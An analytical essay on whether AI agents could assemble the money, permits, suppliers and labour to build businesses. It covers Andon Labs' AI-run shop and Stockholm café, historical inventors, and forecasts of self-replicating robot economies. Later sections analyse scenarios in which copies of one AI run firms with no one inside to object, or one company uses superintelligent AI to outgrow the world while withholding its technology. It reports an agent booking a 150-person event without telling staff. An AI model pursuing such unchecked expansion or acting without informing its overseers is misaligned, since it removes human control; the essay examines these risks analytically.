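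Andon Market's staff disagree with the company about how much Luna manages. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice on the shop's website, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day about orders, prices and schedules, most without human input, and takes harder problems to "the Board". One employee told Pirate Wires that his boss was "a damn near non-entity" and that the job was the easiest he had ever had. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*, as quoted by Slashdot, that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check the back room because that would have left the shop floor unattended. Luna also mistook an electrical cover fixed to the floor for a loose coaster and kept asking him to remove it. He still called it a decent manager, particularly about time off.

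These accounts are consistent if Luna handled the work done in writing, such as emailing suppliers and planning shifts, while the clerk noticed and dealt with whatever happened in the room. An experienced shop manager does both. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about tacit knowledge applies here, since Luna had no document identifying the object on the floor.

### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs opened its café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 and put an agent named Mona, running on Google's Gemini model, in charge. Mona's brief was to run a profitable café, be friendly, and work out the details. According to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), Mona arranged electricity, internet, permits for outdoor seating, job advertisements on LinkedIn, and accounts with wholesalers for bread and pastries. Euronews (2026) gives much the same list, with Andon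 Labs as its source. About 30 people, some with doctorates, applied for the barista's job. Mona chose someone with four years' experience making coffee, which seems a sound decision.

Mona's ordering was much worse. It bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of staff. It ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the baristas warned that they would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were going off too quickly, so it bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf they named the Hall of Shame, according to an Andon Labs post quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the bakery's deadline and the staff had to take sandwiches off the menu.

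Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributes the over-ordering to the context window. Once a past order dropped out of the text the model could see, Mona could no longer take it into account. Better records helped with a similar weakness in Claudius, so ordinary stock-keeping software could probably fix some of this. The eggs and the tinned tomatoes are a different kind of mistake, because an agent with a perfect record of its orders could still fail to consider how a kitchen works.

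On 15 May, PYMNTS ran the cheerful headline *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) had reported earlier that month that the café had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink since opening. Less than $5,000 remained of its budget of over $21,000, so it had spent more than $16,000 in about four weeks. Between 50 and 80 customers came each day, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, many of them out of curiosity. The Associated Press also noted that much of the money had gone on one-off set-up costs, so a loss in the first month meant little by itself.

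The later figures are more worrying. *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that in June a screen in the café showed a starting balance of 300,000 kronor, about $28,000, and a current balance of 18,486 kronor. Mona had lost nearly 94 per cent of its money since the middle of March. It lost another 715 kronor on the morning of the reporter's visit. The starting figure is larger than the one the Associated Press gave, perhaps because it includes money spent before the café opened.

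By then Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to see how a different model would do. After talking to the barista, the reporter called the new Mona more of a busybody. It asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns and whether anyone had tried to sell them some, but on the day of the visit Mona had not ordered any buns, and most of the menu was missing. It had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and arranged a delivery for five o'clock on a Sunday morning although the driver had no key. Changing the model altered Mona's manner more than its memory, which suggests that much of the trouble came from how Andon Labs had set up the agent's records, though this is a guess from one visit.

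The early crowds did not last, and Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reported on 12 November that the café logs fewer than ten purchases on most days. If most of the early visitors bought something, trade has fallen by at least four fifths. On many days Mona's tokens cost as much as the café's revenue or more, even before counting the barista's wages, coffee and rent.

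### Who supplied what

| Complement | What the agents did | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Spent it, and reported on what was left | All the starting money |
| Premises | Arranged painters in San Francisco, electricity and internet in Stockholm | The office space, the two leases |
| Permission | Applied for permits in Stockholm | The permits in San Francisco; legal advice for the vending agents |
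| Suppliers and stock | Found suppliers, chose products and set prices | Wholesaling in the first vending trial; approval of purchases in the second |
| Staff | Advertised, interviewed, chose and scheduled | Employment contracts and guaranteed pay in San Francisco; review of the dismissal |
| Physical work | Gave instructions | All of it |
| Customers | Talked to them | Office staff as a captive market; worldwide publicity for the shop and café |

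Andon Labs chose the city, the premises and the kind of business, which matter more to a shop's chances of success than most of what the manager does afterwards. Petersson's description of these businesses as having no human decision-makers (Fortune, 2026) is therefore roughly fair only for smaller choices, such as which candles or pastries to sell.

Nearly everything the agents did obtain was what Teece calls a generic asset. A wholesaler that supplies bread to a hundred cafés can supply one more at little risk, and a painter can paint a wall without believing in AI. None of the agents had to win over somebody who had a reason to refuse, as Boulton did with Parliament and Swift did with the Grand Trunk railway. They also never had to raise money. Andon Labs provided it to see how the agents would spend it, and had accepted the loss in advance.

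The agents could not create demand. The SFGate reporter found the San Francisco shop empty on a sunny weekday. Customers had to order through Luna by telephone, although a clerk was standing at the counter, and Luna misheard the reporter's order for Olipop, a soda, as a lollipop before the sale went through. Backlund told Good Morning America that Luna could do each task of running a shop, but that something "more strategic" might be missing. That seems right but incomplete. Giving people a reason to buy is a large part of running a shop, and Luna's shop sold presents that few people wanted on a street where they could buy other presents.

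### How far to trust the results

The sales figures overstate the agents' skill, because people visited to see the AI. Both businesses also got free press coverage, which is advertising that no ordinary café could afford. The losses are harder to interpret, since many new shops and cafés run by people also lose money in their first year. Petersson doubts that people could do much better at vending, according to Fortune. Selling from an office fridge beside free drinks is hard for anyone. But without a person running a similar site on the same budget, nobody can tell how much of Luna's loss resulted from its management.

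Andon Labs is also reporting on its own product. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that backed the company, describes it in the profile *Andon Labs* as building autonomous organisations "without humans in the loop". In September 2026 the company announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to its agents, with access to email, phones and banking. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop beyond marketing the company. The founders have been frank about the losses, which is to their credit and makes outright exaggeration less likely. Their frankness does them little harm, however, because exploding eggs get more attention than a café that breaks even. The stories are probably true, but Andon Labs and the reporters picked them because they are funny.

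The age of the models matters too. Sonnet 3.7 ran the first fridge in early 2025, and the best-documented parts of the other trials used models that their makers have since replaced. Luna's move to Fable 5.2 comes closest to testing a current model, but that model took over a shop with poor stock, an awkward till and a lease that runs until 2029.

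## Could a more capable AI get what it needs through the existing economy?

The agents in San Francisco and Stockholm mostly dealt with people who had no reason to refuse them. Watt, Edison and Swift needed help from people who had reasons to refuse, and sometimes from suppliers who had never made anything like the part they wanted. The argument that a much more capable AI could also get this kind of help goes roughly as follows.

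1. A sound idea stalls when it lacks complements.
2. People have obtained missing complements by raising money, signing contracts, hiring and persuading.
3. Most of that work consists of thinking and talking.
4. An AI that is much better than people at thinking and talking could therefore obtain complements faster than people do, and in many fields at once.

The shop agents' clumsiness doesn't refute this argument, which concerns a far more capable AI. The historical cases fit some of its steps better than others.

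### Ideas that fail for other reasons

Missing complements held back Watt's engine and Swift's beef. But Edison had nearly everything he needed at his Ogden ore mill, which failed because richer ore was cheaper. A better planner would have helped there by closing the mill sooner or never opening it.

Some ideas also look sound until people use them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor) describes a program from Epic, an American maker of hospital software, that was supposed to warn doctors of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a great many false alarms. One of its clues was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases doctors had already spotted. Nobody could have bought the missing piece in advance,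 because nobody knew anything was missing. A careful AI might well have caught the antibiotics mistake on paper, but it would have had more trouble predicting that dust would ruin the bearings at Ogden, which Edison's men learned by running the mill.

### Luck, search and persuasion

Builders got complements by raising money and persuading people, but they were also lucky. Watt's engine moved to Soho because Roebuck went bankrupt, and Swift got his beef to New England because the Grand Trunk happened to carry few cattle.

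An AI could rely less on the kind of luck Swift had, because it could write to every railway on the continent in an afternoon and find the one whose owners had little to lose. Searching would not have helped Watt, because only Roebuck held the rights to the engine and only Parliament could extend the patent.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They say that tests that seem to show otherwise involve very little sacrifice, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity.

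Even if they are right, this weakens the argument only a little, because the successful builders seldom asked anyone to act against their own interests. Watt's fee based on coal savings and Edison's free connections left customers with little to lose. The builders' skill was in designing offers that suited the other side, and an AI might be very good at that. The prediction matters more where the other side stood to lose, as the carmakers that Better Place courted did.

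### A 48-month project

Even an AI that did all the thinking and talking almost instantly would have to wait for the rest. If a project takes T₀ months, and the AI can do a share s of the work k times faster, the new length is

T = T₀ · ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. In a hypothetical 48-month project, design and negotiation take 70 per cent of the time, or 33.6 months, and physical work takes the other 14.4. If an AI does the design and negotiation a hundred times faster, that part shrinks to about ten days, but the project still takes 14.7 months, which is only about 3.3 times as fast.

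The table gives the length in months for other assumptions.

| Share of the time the AI can speed up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26.4 | 24.2 | 24.0 |
| 70% | 17.8 | 14.7 | 14.4 |
| 90% | 9.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 |

On the project where the AI handles 70 per cent of the work, making it a hundred times faster instead of ten saves three months, while raising its share of the work to 90 per cent saves more than nine.

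Edison's lighting system took 48 months to go from the newspaper announcement in September 1878 to the opening of the Pearl Street station in September 1882. Digging began a year before the opening and stopped when the ground froze, so about a quarter of the time went on physical work that more thinking would not have shortened much. Some of the earlier work would also have been hard to speed up, since the only sure way to learn how long a lamp lasts is to leave it burning.

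The illustration overstates how much an AI could speed up negotiation. An AI can draft an offer in seconds, but the recipient still has to ask a lawyer and wait for the next board meeting. If design takes 40 per cent of the time and negotiation takes 30 per cent, and negotiation doesn't speed up, the project lasts 29 months instead of 15.

It also partly understates what the AI could do, because it covers only one project. An AI that can run one project can probably run fifty, and fifty factories in 15 months would be a very large change. The AI could also finish sooner by paying more, for instance to lease an existing plant, or by starting to build before it had settled every contract.

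Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, applies similar reasoning to software. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a programmer's work, so a tool that did it instantly would let a team finish 1.5 times as fast. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. He thinks these parts are growing as the coding shrinks.

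That matters for the table, because its most important number is the share of work the AI can take over. In a note on Anthropic's figures for AI-led research, Narayanan predicts that AI will get any work people understand well enough to write down as a task, and that people will keep the work between tasks, which is hard to specify. Silver's entrepreneurs had the same trouble specifying new parts to outside suppliers. An AI that could work out the next step for itself, as a good employee does, would push the share towards the bottom row.

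### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor cite evidence from AI itself, as well as the slow electrification of factories, for their view that AI's effects will take decades. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a suspect will commit another crime, and found that most still ran on decades-old statistical methods. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

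The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group thinks that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious. No hospital board had to approve ChatGPT before doctors started using it, and the reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, with an American Medical Association survey that found about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

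The two surveys almost certainly asked different questions, and both are old. They also concern something different from the argument about complements. A hospital has to change its habits before an AI can help it, but Swift's customers didn't need to change theirs to eat his beef. An AI, or a firm run by one, that made something and sold it at a good price would need much less from its customers than an AI that tried to improve how they worked.

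Regulation is a better argument for delay. Narayanan points out that testing a new medicine often takes thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, so an AI that designed a cure tomorrow would still have to wait for testing. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) adds that people are resisting self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. A better product may therefore still not get permission.

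They treat these obstacles as things to study and reform, and ask whether regulators could speed up drug trials. Narayanan expects such barriers to come down over a couple of decades even if AI models stop improving. The AI Futures Project expects much quicker results because it thinks superintelligent AI could help influence officials to cut red tape, though it concedes that industry, with its robots and factories, presents more barriers than office work.

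The two sides are closer than this suggests. Their joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people. That is roughly the AI the four-step argument assumes. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if it came into use within ten years, their view of AI as a normal technology would have failed. They doubt that a laboratory could build it, because they think it would have to learn from long experience in the world. They admit in their newsletter that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems start designing their own successors.

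### Starting a new firm instead of waiting for old ones

A builder who cannot wait for existing firms to change can start a new one. Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* that the biggest gains from AI will come when firms redesign their work around it. They argue that established firms have the money to do this but little reason to, because they have quarterly targets to meet and a business to protect. New firms have strong reason to try something radical but little money. Rothschild and colleagues expect an entrant without old systems to succeed eventually, after which everyone else will have to follow or lose business.

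The cases support this. Steam-locomotive makers fought the diesel, so General Motors built locomotives itself. NIO designed its own cars after Better Place had shown how hard it was to persuade other carmakers to make compatible ones. But a builder who starts a new firm still needs some people's agreement, though fewer people's than before.

| Who has to agree | Can a new firm get round them? | Earlier case |
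|---|---|---|
| Established firms in the trade | Often, by doing their job itself | Swift opened branches where wholesalers refused him |
| Customers | No, but a good offer can win them over | Edison connected buildings free of charge |
| Regulators and legislators | Only by moving, or by appealing to a higher authority | Edison's London station came under the 1882 Act |
| Owners of something scarce | Only if somebody else has a substitute | Boulton waited for Roebuck's share of the patent |

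An AI could set up a new firm quickly and could probably run it more cheaply than its rivals, but it would still have to deal with the last three groups.

### Firms made of copies

Economists have begun to model firms that employ AI agents alongside people, or no people at all. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, give each worker two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at particular tasks, and coordination is how well a worker works with others. In their main example the tasks are coding and writing. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores, c and w:

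L = 2 / (1/c + 1/w)

A low score in either task sharply reduces the harmonic mean. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 1.8 working alone, as does a writer with the scores reversed. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both tasks, so its competence is 5. An AI that scored 4 at both would be more than twice as competent as either worker alone, but less competent than the firm.

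Competence decides how much each worker produces, and coordination decides how big the firm should be. Output per worker rises at first as a growing firm divides its work more finely. It falls later, because people spend more of their time keeping one another informed. In the example, the best number of workers is

m = 1.75 / (1 − y) − 1

where y is the firm's average coordination score.

| Coordination score | Best size of firm |
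|---|---|
| 0.75 (the human coders and writers) | 6 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Above a score of 1, each extra worker contributes more than is lost to the confusion they cause, and the model's outcome switches abruptly from many small firms to one giant firm. Copies of one AI could plausibly score above 1 because they have the same knowledge, can hand over their work complete and don't compete for promotion. They can also multiply for the price of the computing, whereas the supply of skilled people is fixed.

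If this is right, slow change now is weak evidence of slow change later, because little would happen until the agents crossed the threshold. They do not seem to have crossed it. Imas and colleagues cite 2025 studies in which teams of AI agents failed at 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, and in which adding agents made step-by-step planning 39 to 70 per cent worse. More recently, OpenAI has put thousands of agents to work on open mathematical problems, and its researchers still find it hard to make agents divide the work instead of working independently.

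Imas and colleagues present these outcomes as scenarios that depend on their assumptions, not as forecasts. In the example's smaller market, buyers will pay nothing for output beyond 200 units, so even a firm with perfect coordination runs out of customers, much as the Scheutzes did with their difference engines. The example differs from the history in that its firms need workers, computing and customers, but no foundry, franchise or loan.

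### Who checks the work and who puts up the money

Somebody has to decide whether to trust what an AI firm produces. Catalini, Hui and Wu think this will be the main constraint on growth (*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, 2026). The cost of getting a machine to do a job falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking the job depends on human time and experience, which don't get cheaper. Each cost can be high or low, which gives four cases.

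| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Chatbots, pictures and short pieces of code caught on first, they argue, because a person can check them in seconds.

In a made-up example of the runaway risk zone, a job is worth 100 to a customer, and a trusted person does it for 80. An AI does it for 1, but checking the result properly costs 90. The customer gains 20 by using the person, 9 by using the AI and checking its work, and 99 by using the AI without checking, though somebody else may bear the loss if the work is bad. Catalini and colleagues fear that competition will push firms to skip the check.

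Using a second AI as the checker would be cheap, but it may have the same blind spots as the first. Anthropic ran into a similar problem when it put an AI agent called Seymour Cash in charge of Claudius, its AI shopkeeper, because both ran on the same model.

How much checking an agent needs depends on how predictably it fails. Narayanan gives the example of an agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If it always succeeds at the same tasks, a firm can identify them and stop checking them, but if it fails at random, somebody has to check everything. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that an agent can currently be any two of general-purpose, automatic and fit for high-stakes work, but not all three.

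The historical builders also needed ways for customers to check what they were paying for. Watt's customers argued with him over how much coal they had saved, and Morgan's office counted lamp hours to test Edison's meter. These checks took effort, but little compared with the value of the coal and the light. An AI that sold electricity or steel would be in a similar position, because a buyer can test steel without understanding how the AI made it. It would have a much harder time selling legal advice or a drug, because buyers can't test those as easily.

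Raising money poses the same difficulty, because a lender would be paying for something nobody can check yet. Intelligence can reduce the amount a builder needs, as Edison's feeders did by saving copper, but Edison still ran out of cash building stations for other towns. Catalini and colleagues expect profits to go to whoever will insure an AI's work against failure. An AI builder without savings might have as much trouble finding such an insurer as Watt had finding Boulton.

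### A name on the contract

An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot sign a lease, own a factory or go to court in its own right, as Boulton could. That is why Andon Labs signed the lease for the shop in San Francisco and employs its staff.

An AI could do a great deal through a company, though, because a company is a legal person. It would need people to own the company and sit on its board. Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, requires every director to be human. One willing owner might be enough, so this is a smaller obstacle than it sounds. But that owner could stop the AI at any time and would have to answer for what it did. Rothschild and colleagues expect most firms to keep agents in advisory roles until there are routine ways to inspect what an agent did and to get redress when it goes wrong.

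Builders also had reputations and friends. Boulton could borrow from friends to pay his workmen, and Swift began his eastern trade with the help of relatives. A new AI has neither, though it could build a reputation faster than a person by keeping its word in thousands of small deals at once. Its copies would probably share that reputation, so if one copy cheated a supplier, other suppliers would have good reason to distrust them all.

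Partners trusted each other partly because they all had something to lose. Edison and his associates had their own money in the factories, and Swift's wholesalers shared in the profits from his beef. An AI could offer people shares too, and most would probably accept. But they could not easily know what the AI wanted from the deal, or what it would lose by breaking its word. Bankruptcy frightened Boulton, but it might not matter to an AI unless somebody had designed it to care.

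Copies of one AI working together might need fewer independent partners. If they all pursue the same goal, as Imas and colleagues suppose, they would avoid the quarrels that lost Babbage his workshop. People outside the firm might find that alarming, because a firm with no independent partners has nobody inside it who is likely to object to what it does.

### Building where people can see it

A system takes months or years to build, and much of it is visible. Edison had to dig up streets, and he announced his plans in a newspaper four years before he could carry them out. Mine owners learned of Watt's patent Bill in time to fight it in Parliament. But opponents can also be slow. The butchers' inspection laws came about eleven years after Swift began shipping beef year-round. An AI that built quickly might finish before its opponents organised.

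AI would help a project's opponents too. Narayanan notes that it has already made filing lawsuits much easier, and he and Kapoor think that in fields such as law, productivity gains often go into an arms race that leaves nobody much better off. A neighbour who wanted to block a factory could produce a hundred pages of objections in an evening. So getting permission for a project might not get any faster.

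Some people would object whatever the AI was building. Narayanan calls a future in which AI owns and runs companies "already dystopian", however well it behaves, because of what it would do to human dignity and democratic government. In the joint statement in Asterisk, he and Kapoor agreed with the *AI 2027* group that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of technology companies or data centres, though the group thinks it might make sense to hand important decisions to an AI once people have rigorously shown that it is safe. If governments wrote such limits into law, a capable AI might have the money, the design and willing suppliers but no lawful way to go ahead.

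Visibility protects people only against projects that need a site, suppliers or a licence. The same statement warns that a company could improve its AI rapidly in secret, and asks governments to watch for this. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that somebody who wants to misuse AI does not have to wait for organisations to adopt it. The obstacles that might slow an AI building a steelworks would do little to slow a cyberattack, so the paper calls on governments to strengthen society's defences in advance.

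## Could AI build its own industrial base?

Edison made his own dynamos, but he bought the iron and copper from other firms and hired people to do the work. An AI with enough capable robots might eventually need neither suppliers nor workers. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, consider what would happen if robots ran factories that made more robots and factories. Physical output would grow like a population. In Kording and Marinescu's terms, AI would raise P, the physical part of the economy that limits what extra intelligence can do.

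Davidson and Hadshar call the paper a rough research note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. They divide the process into three stages and think people could choose to stop it at any of them.

### Directed workers, robot factories and tiny machines

At first people would still do the physical work, with AI directing them. Workers might carry phones or wear sensors so that an AI could watch and advise each of them. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains. Individual workers would become about twice as productive, better organisation would make firms about three times as productive, and office workers displaced by AI would move into manual work and double its workforce. The product is 12, which they round to about 10. In a forum version of *The Industrial Explosion*, they argue that this gain could come within a few years.

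The estimate of a threefold gain is based on the gap between average firms and very good ones. Some of that gap reflects better equipment, which advice can't supply. Davidson and Hadshar choose a smaller gap to allow for this, but the figure is still a guess. Workers also have to follow the advice, which the clerk at Andon Market did not always do.

Robots would take over as people ran out of ways to work faster. A group of factories would make parts for the machines that make other parts, and together they could reproduce the whole group, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Many early robots would probably look like people, because most equipment suits human workers.

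Finally, the machines would shrink. Small things generally reproduce faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface for their weight and can take in materials faster. Davidson and Hadshar use living things to guess how fast machines could reproduce. Some bacteria double in hours but are probably too simple to rebuild an economy. Fruit fly populations can double in days in ideal conditions, and rat populations in about six weeks. From this, Davidson and Hadshar conclude that machines might eventually double in days or weeks. Flies show that something with a brain can reproduce that quickly, but they don't have to make machine tools, as an industrial base would.

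### How long robots would take to double

Much of the argument depends on how quickly robots could double their number at the start, with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate this in two ways. One treats factories as machines for making more factories:

doubling time = value of physical capital / value it adds in a year

In 2022 American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so it could in principle replace itself in about 2.1 years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management might cut that time by a factor of two to four. But complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out wages, which are very roughly half the cost of producing capital. They expect running factories day and night to make up for the wages, and estimate that replacement would take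 about a year or less.

The other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the average pace does $240,000 of work a year, so if it costs $100,000 it pays for itself in five months. But the robots would soon need new factories, whose cost is normally recovered over many years. Recovering a ten-year cost in one year raises the yearly charge tenfold. Doubling in five months would also mean building factories in weeks. These corrections lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. Replacing paid office and design work with cheap AI might then halve it.

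Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less, with good reason. Even if a robot earns back its price in wages, somebody still has to supply its motors and bearings, and wages for the same work would fall as robots became common.

Davidson and Hadshar give the result as about a year in one place and a few years in another. The difference matters because robots should get cheaper as factories make more of them. Based on other industries, they expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. A technology that improved at the pace of the whole economy would take three doublings. The table applies this to ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase.

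| Doublings needed before growth becomes twice as fast | Years for ten doublings if the first takes 1 year | Years if the first takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 16.1 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Robots never get cheaper | 10 | 30 |

With three doublings, a slower start turns a five-year transformation into a sixteen-year one.

These curves are unreliable when extended very far, since Davidson and Hadshar's most aggressive case ends with the number of robots doubling in less than a second. They also warn that some other kind of machine or building might get cheaper more slowly than robots. If it had no substitute, it would hold back everything else, as Hughes's reverse salients did.

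### Robots at the end of 2026

The International Federation of Robotics counted 5 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. At that rate the number doubles about every eight years. That growth reflects factories' demand for robots, so it is weak evidence of how fast robots could copy themselves.

Shipments of humanoid robots are growing much faster, from a tiny base. Makers shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to HumanoidMegaHub, which cites Counterpoint Research. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a consistent figure for the first half. The year's total should therefore reach about 50,000.

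Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites Alex Zhou, the founder of LinkerBot, who estimates that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but that only a few thousand were working. Buyers wanted most of the rest for entertainment. Theme parks, shops and public venues account for most of the recent growth.

Agility Robotics, which has the longest commercial record in humanoids, took in $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and had three robots at its main customer. It also has a $300 million order from a related company for 1,000 robots, to ship in 2027. The warehouse operator GXO may take up to 1,000 humanoids from the robot maker Apptronik over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). These figures are not evidence that robots can yet run a robot factory without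 people.

Better AI might change that quickly. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that robots have mainly lacked good control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for more than fifty years, and people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. If a person can do skilled work through a machine, an AI that matches the person should be able to as well.

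That is a good argument about skill, but the economics also depend on price and on how long the robots last. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock and pays for itself in six weeks. Agility's order works out at $300,000 a robot, though the price may include services. At that price, the same robot would need 60 weeks of nonstop work to pay for itself.

### An economy that copies itself

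Davidson and Hadshar's factory calculation covers only manufacturing, not mines or power stations. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, includes them. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 and what equipment each held. He then applies a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if machines did all the work.

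Binder estimates that an economy that can manufacture its workers would double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output and people consumed the rest, it would double every 20 months. He assumes no new technology. Growth would be faster than today's because such an economy could use far more factories.

The first doubling would be slower. The world has few capable robots and few of the machine tools needed to make more, so Binder expects total output to take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the next. A reader who reposted Binder's podcast interview with Moorhouse (2026) commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". The comment is fair because his calculation assumes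 AI that can already do everything a worker does.

Binder argues that a few jobs robots can't do need not hold up production. If robots can do all but one task in twenty, the workers they replace can move to the remaining tasks, and output can grow twentyfold before labor runs short. This works only if the displaced workers can learn those tasks, which is more plausible for driving a forklift than for building the machines that print computer chips.

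Power supply looks like less of an obstacle than today's solar panels would imply. Those panels take about a year to produce as much energy as they took to make, and only then add to the supply. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*, Binder sketches a much lighter system, designed with help from the AI model Claude Opus 4.7. Its parts need to last only one year instead of 25. With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would produce as much energy as it took to make in about ten days. After adding the energy needed to build the factories and the time materials spend in transit, Binder estimates that the system could double in ten days to a month.

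Some parts of the design, notably a new type of solar cell, have not reached large-scale production. Binder also concedes that robots and silicon chips, with their long supply chains, might set a tighter limit than energy and are harder to work out from first principles. The design is strong evidence that physics allows very fast growth in power supply, but a sound design can go unbuilt for a long time, as Babbage's second engine did for about 140 years.

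### Better chips and more of them

AI could also improve the chips it runs on and make more of them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three loops in which better AI leads to more computing power, or better use of it, which in turn leads to better AI.

| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that progress speeds up from this loop alone | Room for improvement |
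|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip design and technology | Many months to refit factories and print new chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 100,000-fold, using energy available on Earth |

Each loop speeds up only if doubling the effort more than doubles the result. Forethought's central estimate for software is that doubling the research effort doubles efficiency 1.2 times, making the software about 2.3 times as efficient. The same computers can then run 2.3 times as many AI researchers, so the next round goes faster. But the estimate ranges from 0.4 to 3.6 doublings. At 0.4, twice the effort makes the software only 1.3 times as efficient, and progress slows down.

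Chip production has the best odds because twice as many robots can build about twice as many factories, and any improvement in the robots would raise that further. Forethought calls its percentages very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

So the loop most likely to keep accelerating is also the slowest to start. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, AI software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then stalls, and further progress requires new chips and factories. The length of the delay depends on how quickly chip-making can expand.

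### Selling ordinary products to pay for robots

People who debate whether one country or company could outgrow the rest of the world have suggested how it might fund its expansion. In their scenario, a company that alone has superintelligent AI sells ordinary products and spends the proceeds on raw materials and labour, which it uses to build robots and factories that it keeps. It never sells the technology that would let others catch up. Once its robot economy is larger than the rest of the world's, it no longer needs the money. Edison did something similar on a small scale when he sold stand-alone lighting plants to keep his factories busy before Pearl Street opened.

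Suppose the company's robot economy starts at a hundredth of the size of the rest of the world's, which stands still. With a doubling every year, it catches up in 6.6 years. If growth becomes twice as fast after every three doublings, it needs about 4.7 years. A rival with the same technology changes the picture, because a lead multiplies output by

2^(length of lead / doubling time)

Binder points out that if production doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. By the same formula, a six-month lead means 1.4 times. A company only a few months ahead would have to stop its rivals from catching up, or find much faster ways to build.

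The company would also need things that other firms own. A supplier with no competitors could demand a large share of the gains, or wait a few months for another company to develop similar AI and then bargain with both. Supporters of the scenario reply that the company could buy the supplier, hire its staff or steal its designs. Stealing designs is a crime, and the designs would not include everything the supplier's engineers know. The company could also approach the supplier's own suppliers, but it would have to wait for them to make the parts.

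### What the forecasts skip

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that many forecasts of this kind claim both that AI will improve very fast once it can do AI research and that enough excellent AI workers could then invent almost anything within a year or two. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, finds the first claim quite plausible but objects that hardly anyone has checked the second. A nuclear weapon is probably much harder to develop than an axe, whoever does the work, so development time depends on the technology as well as the worker.

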